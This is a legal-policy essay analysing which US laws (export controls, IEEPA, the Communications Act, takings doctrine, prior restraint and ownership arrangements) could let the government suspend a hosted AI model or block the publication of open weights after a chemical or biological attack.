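The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule applies to people on work visas but not to permanent residents.

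Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Such controls can be imposed by a letter to an individual company, but the section covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. The House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler later testified that BIS had held no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not require one.

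Lutnick's other ground was a regulation against helping foreign military intelligence, which lets BIS demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could pose that risk, but says there is no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. Restricting people with no connection to those services seems unlikely to reduce the risk.

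### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order also depended on the assumption that using Fable 5 from abroad counts as receiving an export. The user receives text, while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider. If providing that text is not an export, Commerce had no power over ordinary users.

Commerce's past advice favours the company. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told businesses that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the software or its source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests most members thought BIS lacked it. A judge would probably give the bill, which has not become law, less weight than the three opinions, because Congress can pass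 a law just to remove doubt about what existing law allows.

The wording of the deemed-export rule supports the same conclusion. The rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has said potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable 5 users see less of the model than buyers of ordinary software see of the program.

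The government's best answer to this is that rivals could copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude, and government lawyers would certainly quote those complaints. But because distillation takes so many questions, the argument supports limiting heavy or suspicious use better than banning every foreign user.

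Government lawyers could also treat the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could meet that definition if it helped someone build a controlled cyber tool. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless sets out the general case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control.

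The argument that a model's answers can be exports would be stronger after a biological attack than it was in June. The Commerce Department already controls exports of know-how for producing listed pathogens and toxins, unless the information is public. If a model had given a foreign user unpublished instructions for making one of them, the developer would have a hard time arguing that it had exported nothing. The government would still have to explain why it needed to ban all foreign use instead of requiring a better filter on questions about pathogens.

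Lutnick raised the question of whether all foreign use of a hosted model is an export, and the company has the better case on it. The government's case is much stronger for foreign employees who can access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But strictly enforcing a rule against their access would lock out some of the researchers who could fix the model.

### Why no court decided

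Congress made such orders unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Anthropic used successfully against the Pentagon. A judge in an export case therefore could not set the order aside merely because the evidence was thin or the reasoning poor.

Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the textile maker Esquel, which Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, because the company was unlikely to show the clear violation it needed. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

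Legion had to bring its case under these rules. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and that Legion had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its argument about what "export" means was good, but it would have had to persuade a judge that Commerce's reading was plainly wrong, which is harder than showing that another reading is better.

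The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that, or on whether using a hosted model is an export.

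Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. It had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and it was negotiating with the officials who could end the outage. It publicly thanked the administration while its models were offline. A government can therefore use a legally doubtful power for weeks with little risk that a court will rule against it, and can withdraw the order if a judge seems sympathetic to the company.

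### The same letter after a chemical or biological attack

After a chemical or biological attack, Commerce could use its rule for items that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, instead of the military-intelligence rule Lutnick used. BIS can invoke the weapons rule by letter, and it would fit a worldwide order much better. Commerce has no equally good rule for a radiological device, because its nuclear rule covers nuclear explosives and the production of nuclear fuel.

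Another rule restricts the "support", including services, that Americans can provide for chemical or biological weapons. The government could apply it without proving that the model or anything else had been exported. The company would reply that the rule is meant for foreign weapons programmes and that answering millions of customers does not support one. The company might well be right, but it would be making that argument in the week of an attack, and its executives would risk prison if they were wrong.

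None of these rules requires anyone to have died. An official has to find an unacceptable risk, so the letter is as easy to send after a mass panic as after an attack that kills many people. It is probably the quickest legal tool available after a panic.

The great weakness of an export order is that export law gives the government little power over an American who uses a model at home. The June order reached Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A second order may work less well, because developers now have good commercial reasons to verify nationality, and a company that could do so would cut off foreigners and keep its American customers. If the attacker were an American, imitators in the United States could then keep using the model.

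### IEEPA and its need for a foreign interest

IEEPA, a 1977 statute, gives the President wider powers than export law but ties them to foreign threats. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury usually does this by freezing assets and barring Americans from doing business with the people concerned.

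Both requirements are easy to meet if a foreign state or terrorist group is behind the attack. The President could freeze the attacker's accounts and forbid AI companies from serving it. Since 2001 he has also been able to block property during an investigation, which would help if attribution took months. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, a precedent for treating access to a computer system as a transaction the President can block.

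To shut the model down for everyone under IEEPA, the president would have to find a foreign interest in the model or the company. Government lawyers might point to the foreign sovereign funds that have invested in Anthropic. But shareholders do not normally own a company's servers or software, and if a small foreign stake were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large company in America. A judge would be right to resist such a broad reading. If the attacker was American and acted alone, there might also be no foreign threat to declare.

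The Supreme Court has recently become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held 6–3 that the President's power under the statute to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling would help an AI company argue that judges should not find a general power over domestic industry in a law about foreign threats. It would not directly protect the company from a shutdown, because the statute expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions and a shutdown is a prohibition.

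IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Harvard Law Review calls IEEPA an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export law. That seems right for a ban on a whole model, but IEEPA would be a good basis for cutting off a named foreign group's access.

### Section 706 and the threat of war

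Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. The power over wire facilities applies only in a war or a threat of war. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Almost any CBR incident would count as a public peril or disaster. But to act against a hosted model, the President would need the power that depends on war or a threat of war, because a data centre is not a radio station and users reach the model mostly through cables. He could proclaim a threat of war after an attack by a foreign state, and judges would hesitate to second-guess him. After an accident such as Goiânia, or an attack by a domestic group such as Aum Shinrikyo, it would be hard to identify a country with which there was a threat of war.

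The company's objection that a data centre is not a communication facility would depend on the Act's definition of wire communication, which includes equipment and services "incidental to" the transmission of messages. Government lawyers would say the definition covers a server that receives a question and sends back an answer. The company would make the more natural argument that a newspaper doesn't become a telephone company just because its readers use the internet.

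Even if a President overcame both problems, the power might be too broad. Closing an entire data centre to stop one model would also stop the work of every other customer in the building. Officials could instead take control of the facility and switch off only the model, but then the government would owe compensation.

### An act of Congress

Congress can act without a foreign interest or a threat of war, and it has already required a popular online service to close or be sold. In April 2024 it passed a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect.

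The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech and asked whether it served an important purpose unrelated to the content of that speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. They accepted that Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users. A law against a model that helps people make poisons would have at least as serious a purpose. Congress would have to show that the law targeted the danger, not the opinions of the model or its developer.

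An AI company could make two arguments that TikTok could not. First, the Court relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of TikTok, and called its ruling narrow. Second, TikTok could in principle be sold to an acceptable buyer, while a sale would not make a dangerous model safer. The company might also argue that a law naming it was a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial that the Constitution forbids. Congress could largely avoid this objection by writing a general law that applied to any model meeting a stated test and let the developer back online once it had fixed the problem.

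The usual objection to waiting for Congress is that it is slow. The TikTok bill became law 50 days after its introduction, and then gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. Congress can act much faster after an attack. It authorised military force three days after 9/11. But a statute also depends on a President who will enforce it. TikTok was offline for less than a day in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while he arranged a sale.

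### Would the government have to pay?

A shutdown costs the owner money, but the government doesn't take possession of anything. The compensation that coal-mine and laundry owners won after wartime seizures is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company could recover. Courts treat an order like this as a regulation, and the government seldom has to compensate owners for losses caused by regulation.

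The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that the city owed the owners of Grand Central Terminal nothing for refusing to let them build an office tower on top of it. Judges weigh how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

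Anthropic would almost certainly have lost such a claim over the June order. The outage lasted less than three weeks and affected two products out of many. The company could hardly say it never expected such an order, since it had publicly argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It had wanted Congress to set up a fair process first, but that objection is about how officials acted and does little to show that the government owed it money.

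The rulings on COVID-19 closures would help the government too. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in April 2020 that the governor owed no compensation to businesses he had temporarily closed, because the state was protecting public health. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owners of a holiday home in Dare County, North Carolina, after the county had kept non-residents out for 45 days. A company closed for a month to stop an epidemic would also get no compensation, and a claim after a mass panic might fail too if officials had honestly believed there was a danger.

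Landlords did better in 2024, when a federal appeals court let them pursue a claim over the national eviction ban because the government had forced them to keep tenants on their property. An AI company could use that ruling if officials made it keep serving certain users, but not if they made it stop serving them.

A long shutdown would be a closer case. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and left the question to the *Penn Central* test. But land keeps most of its value while the owner waits, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year, so a ban of that length could destroy nearly all of the model's value. The government would reply that the developer still had its staff, its chips and its other models. In 1958 the Supreme Court denied compensation to owners of gold mines that the government had closed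 for almost three years during World War II.

If officials ordered the company to delete the weights, they would rely on *United States v. Caltex* (1952) to refuse compensation. At the end of 1941 the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel but refused to pay for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two, comparing the demolition to pulling down a house to stop the spread of a fire. The comparison works only while the danger is immediate. The Japanese entered Manila two days after the demolition, whereas officials could lock a model's weights away and decide later whether to destroy them.

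Customers would have the weakest claims. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that a buyer called Omnia had a valuable contract to purchase. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A hospital that had paid for a year's access to a model would probably have to seek compensation from the developer under their contract, rather than from the government.

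## Stopping publication: from The Progressive in 1979 to open-weight models

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, but no developer can do that to a model whose weights it has published. A government that fears an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication. If weights count as speech, an order blocking their publication is a prior restraint, which American judges almost never allow. A federal judge allowed one in 1979, blocking The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The order lasted about six months, until other people published the secret.

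### The hydrogen-bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, thought that official secrecy about nuclear weapons gave Americans a false sense of security. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works, and said he had used only unclassified sources. In February 1979 an editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical facts. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

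The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids anyone to disclose "restricted data" if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The term covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, no matter who produced the data, unless the government has declassified it. A private citizen's own work can therefore be secret as soon as he writes it down. The Act also lets the government ask a judge for an injunction.

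Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, granted a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. AI researchers would now call this uplift. The argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually did not persuade him, because in some periods of history "time itself may be very important".

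He then compared the two mistakes he might make. A later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo the nuclear war that could result if he wrongly let it publish. He called this the "disparity of risk".

Warren also had to explain why he was not following the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. That history was at least three years old, he wrote, and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment. Most importantly, no specific statute had forbidden the newspapers to publish, whereas Congress had passed one on nuclear data. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute. That position is legally doubtful, because two justices in the 1971 majority stressed that Congress had not given the government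 the power to block publication. No appeals court ever ruled on Warren's view.

The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. It warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, but this did not lead to a settlement.

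### Why the government gave up

The secret was less secure than officials had claimed. Two classified reports had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, for several years because someone had declassified them by mistake. In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was out. He refused, ruling that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that recent newspaper articles only speculated about what Morland had described accurately and in detail.

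Physicists at another government laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper printed his letter in September, and several others threatened to. The government dropped the case, the appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

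Warren's order bound one magazine and the people connected with it, so the government would have needed a new lawsuit to stop each newspaper. Model weights would be even harder to contain, because anyone who obtains the file can upload a perfect copy without understanding it, whereas Hansen had to understand the physics before he could write his letter.

### Code and gun files in court

Later cases tested whether the First Amendment protects computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to post it online where foreigners could read it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority treated source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as a way for cryptographers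 to exchange ideas. It held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials unlimited discretion and did not assure applicants of a prompt ruling from a judge.

The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the opinion binds no court today.

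Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

A government that wanted to ban the publication of weights would get more help from a case about DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit sided with the government and upheld an injunction against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected films. The court agreed that the program was partly speech, but it applied a less demanding test because Congress had restricted the program for what it did to a DVD, not for any idea it expressed. The injunction also barred the site from linking to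 copies elsewhere. Mark and Scher show that courts have often upheld limits on software in this way without settling whether software is speech. In 2008, for instance, a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

The longest dispute is over files published by Defense Distributed, a Texas company, that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend that restriction while the lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The two judges in the majority reasoned, much as Warren had, that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while files released by mistake would stay online permanently. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication.

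New Jersey then threatened to sue the company, and four months later made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge on 12 February. It held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The court did not decide whether any particular file was speech, because the company's complaint had mixed printer-ready files with text documents about gun laws and had not explained how people used each kind. A trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, but it had declined.

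*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, describes the Third Circuit's ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files as both a new test and a new obstacle. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, but only if judges find their code expressive enough. The Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) claims that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. The petition was docketed on 12 August, when the justices had not yet agreed to hear the case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New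 Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

### Are weights speech?

The government's best argument is that nobody can read weights. Mark and Scher compare them with object code, which the Bernstein panel did not protect. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. For the same reason, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues think in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that the case for restricting weights may be stronger than the case for restricting other software. Scher has a stake in the question because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of the most dangerous AI. But his paper advises lawmakers to assume that judges will protect AI models strongly.

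A developer could answer that a language model's function is to produce language. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. A ban on publishing weights would similarly restrict a tool that people use to write, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers.

The developer could also use the Third Circuit's test. Some researchers study weights directly to learn how models work, and developers often publish weights with a paper so that other scientists can check and extend the results. Those look like expressive uses, and to avoid Defense Distributed's mistake, the developer would describe them in detail in its complaint. The government would reply that few people who download a model examine its weights.

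Rulings on what models write offer limited help. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a claim against Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Even a firm ruling that outputs are speech would not settle whether the weights that produce them are also speech.

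The government has the better argument on whether a bare file of weights is speech, but the question is close enough that a careful judge might avoid it by assuming that speech is at stake, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok. The outcome would then depend on which First Amendment test the judge applied.

### Four tests for a ban

If weights are not speech, the government needs only a valid statute and a sensible reason to stop their publication. If they are speech, the legal test depends on the government's reason. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, the test under which TikTok lost, when a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content. They apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content, and the government must then prove that its purpose is compelling and that it has restricted no more speech than necessary.

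An order that forbids one publisher to print one text is a classic prior restraint and faces the strictest test. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court may block it. A licensing scheme that applies to every developer is easier to defend. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, a quick decision, access to a judge and a rule that the government must justify any refusal. An emergency order written hastily for a single developer would probably lack most of these.

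The table gives a rough estimate of the government's chances under each approach.

| How a judge sees the ban | What the government must show | Chances before any attack | Chances after an attack linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A valid statute and a rational purpose | Good, if there is a statute | Good, if there is a statute |
| Weights are speech, but the ban targets what they do | An important purpose and not much excess restriction | Fair | Good |
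| The ban targets what the model says | A compelling purpose and narrow tailoring | Poor | Fair |
| The ban is a classic prior restraint | Near-certain, immediate and irreparable damage | Very poor | Fair only if imitators are active |

The government would describe its ban as a limit on what the model does. A ban on the weights of all models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would fit that description well, but it would cover many harmless models. A ban on models that can explain how to make a pathogen would be narrower, but officials would have to read each model's answers to decide whether the ban covered it. The developer would argue that this ban restricts content. Mark and Scher concede that tests for biological danger may well lead a court to apply strict scrutiny.

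They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, although nobody had shown that the groups were about to attack the United States. The decision helps the government show that preventing future attacks is a compelling purpose. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with a listed group and left people free to speak independently. A developer that posts weights publicly is not coordinating with a terrorist who downloads them.

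### What an attack would change

In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought a prior restraint on AI research would fail without hard evidence, because AI had not yet caused destruction on that scale. After a mass-casualty attack, the government could cite the deaths as evidence. It would still have to connect them to the weights it wanted to suppress, and the attacker might have used a different model.

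The connection would be strongest if the attacker had used a hosted model and a developer was about to publish the weights of a similarly capable model. The government's lawyers would argue that publication would permanently give every imitator what the attacker had. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, the case for banning the next release would be weaker, because imitators could already download the first one. The government would have to show that the new model was considerably more dangerous, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' would take too long to help.

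After a mass panic with few deaths, the government would have little more evidence than before. Fear of a model does not show that publishing it will cause immediate damage, so a judge applying Stewart's test should refuse the order. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government might still win a short delay.

The government may need only a short delay. Warren and the Fifth Circuit both weighed the harm of wrongly blocking publication against the harm of wrongly allowing it. That argument is especially strong for weights, because a developer that wins its case can still publish a month later, while the government can never undo a release. A month is a long time in this industry, as developers would point out, but they could keep selling access to the hosted version while they waited, which Anthropic could not do in June. I expect most judges would grant a pause of a few weeks after a real attack,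 and would become more sceptical each time the government asked to extend it.

The government would have a stronger case if it offered alternatives. It could let the developer publish its paper and training code, as Warren would have let *The Progressive* print everything except the technical passages. It could give outside researchers supervised access to the weights, or permit the release of a version trained without the most dangerous biology. If officials had considered none of these, a judge applying strict scrutiny could easily rule against them for that reason alone.

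### The missing statute

The government also needs a law that allows the ban. Congress has passed no law like the Atomic Energy Act for chemical or biological information. Even that Act would not cover information about most radiological devices, because its definition of restricted data concerns atomic weapons and the materials that fuel them or a reactor. The caesium that contaminated Goiânia is not one of those materials. A model that could reproduce a nuclear weapon design might fall under the Act, but Bullock and colleagues think the government is somewhat unlikely to apply it to AI without new legislation.

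Another federal law makes it a crime to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends it to aid a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no particular recipient in mind.

Export law is another possible basis for stopping publication, since posting a file online makes it available abroad. But the Commerce Department's rules exclude software and technology that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Secret weights on a company's server can fall under the rules, but generally not after the company posts them for anyone to download. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the rules generally cannot restrict the publication of free and open-source software. The same exclusion keeps ordinary university research out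 of the licensing system, which spares the department many First Amendment lawsuits.

The exclusion is a regulation, so the department can change it without Congress. The department has long made an exception for some encryption software, and in 2020 it added one for files posted online that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun. It could write a similar exception for the weights of models that meet some test of biological danger. It could do so within days of an attack, because the export-control statute exempts it from the usual public comment period. A developer would then have to sue for an injunction, whereas in 1979 the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop the magazine.

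In January 2025 the Biden administration considered controlling open weights but exempted them from its rule on the spread of AI technology, judging that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights.

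IEEPA's exemption for informational materials leaves a similar gap. The exemption covers these materials in any format, and the statute lists publications, films, recordings and artworks as examples. Bullock and colleagues find it unclear whether weights qualify. The government would argue that people read, watch or listen to all the listed examples, unlike weights. The developer would argue that Congress wrote the exemption broadly to keep presidents from blocking the flow of information across borders. The export-control statute incorporates the same exemption, so a new Commerce rule would face the same argument.

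The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism, an exception that seems well suited to a CBR case. However, the exception refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a developer could argue that it no longer applies to anything. A judge would probably be reluctant to accept such a technical argument after an attack, and Congress could remove the doubt with a one-sentence amendment.

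### Withheld, hosted and downloaded weights

Before a model's weights are released, the developer holds the only copies, officials know where to send an order blocking publication, and the company can comply without taking any action. The main risk is a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public message board. A ban would also need to cover transfers to business partners, since any of them could leak the weights too.

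If the weights are already public, officials could order a website to remove them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known site for sharing models, and it can disable a download page quickly. In 2022 it disabled downloads of a model that a YouTuber had trained on abusive message-board posts. A removal order would stop casual users and careful businesses, and the DVD case gives the government a respectable precedent for one. Officials should tell Hugging Face to preserve its download records before it deletes anything, because the records might help investigators find the attacker.

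Taking down a model would do little to stop a determined user from getting it. People often compress a popular model or retrain it slightly and post the result under another name, so officials would have to find every variant. Copies also circulate on file-sharing networks and on Chinese sites such as ModelScope. When New Jersey threatened Defense Distributed in 2018, the company took its gun files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives. Models could be shared the same way, since even the largest open-weight ones would fit on a portable hard drive.

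Nobody could recall the copies of a model that people had already downloaded. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 printed copies of an issue with an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, which was possible because the publisher still had them. Hugging Face cannot delete files from its customers' computers and does not know who has passed them on. If Congress made possession a crime, universities and companies would delete their copies, but the people the government most feared would keep theirs. The police would need a warrant for each computer they wanted to search.

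### Models from China

An American ban would bind American developers, but many of the most important open-weight models come from China. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes that Chinese institutions were producing most of the leading open reasoning models by early 2026, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu AI's GLM. The paper is an opinionated preprint. Its point about China is easier to accept than its claim that open models had caught up with the frontier, which goes too far because the most capable models released since then have been hosted ones.

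The Commerce Department could not order a developer in Hangzhou to withhold its next model. It could pressure American websites and cloud companies to drop Chinese models, and the President might try to use IEEPA against the developers. But IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers imports as well as exports, so a free download from China would raise the same dispute as an upload from California. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Such a law would get around IEEPA's exemption but would not resolve the First Amendment problem. It would affect only people within reach of American courts, so an attacker elsewhere could keep downloading the models. European governments would have to use their own powers to restrict them.

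A ban on American releases would therefore, at best, delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is a year old and concerns general ability, so the lag in dangerous biology could be longer or shorter. If the estimate is still roughly right, a Chinese developer could publish something close to the banned model within a few months. The delay could still help if the government used it to improve screening of DNA orders or to distribute vaccines. Without such a plan, a ban would mostly lead law-abiding Americans to switch to Chinese models.

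## AIG, Fannie Mae and Intel: control through ownership and conservatorship

A ban on publishing weights leaves a developer's owners in charge of everything else. To make those other decisions, a government can try to become an owner or appoint a manager in the owners' place. Washington did this in 2008 with the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2025 it bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, all without occupying a plant. AIG needed money within hours, Congress had just passed a statute that let officials appoint a manager for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Intel agreed to a deal. A solvent AI company in the week after an attack would probably not need the money, and no statute would let officials appoint a manager, so the government would have to get the company's consent.

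### AIG, 2008: shares in exchange for a loan

AIG had sold guarantees on mortgage securities, and when those securities lost value, its trading partners demanded tens of billions of dollars in collateral. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion. In return, it required interest of about 12%, a new chief executive and 79.9% of the company. The directors had a few hours to decide and accepted that evening, because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

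The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The section has no provision for taking shares. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government. In *Starr International v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims held in 2015 that the Fed had no power to demand ownership in return for a loan. He still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

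In 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality as well. It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had already decided not to sue. No binding decision therefore settles whether the Fed could take the shares. Under this ruling, if an AI company's directors agree to give the government a stake, investors who object will struggle to undo the deal.

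The Fed could not make the same offer to an AI company today. Congress amended section 13(3) in 2010 so that emergency loans must be open to a broad group of borrowers and may not be designed to save one company from bankruptcy. Congress would have to pass a separate law, with its own funding, to rescue a single AI developer.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a manager appointed under a prepared law

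Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. Congress created both companies, but investors owned their shares. As their losses grew in the summer of 2008, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July. The act created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and listed the grounds on which it could appoint itself a company's conservator, such as too little capital or the consent of the company's directors. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted the power to put public money into the companies, and had told senators that he might never have to use it if investors knew he had it. The agency took over both companies on 6 September.

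Both boards consented. The agency took over all the powers of the directors, managers and shareholders and replaced the two chief executives, but the shares continued to trade. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and in return received senior shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

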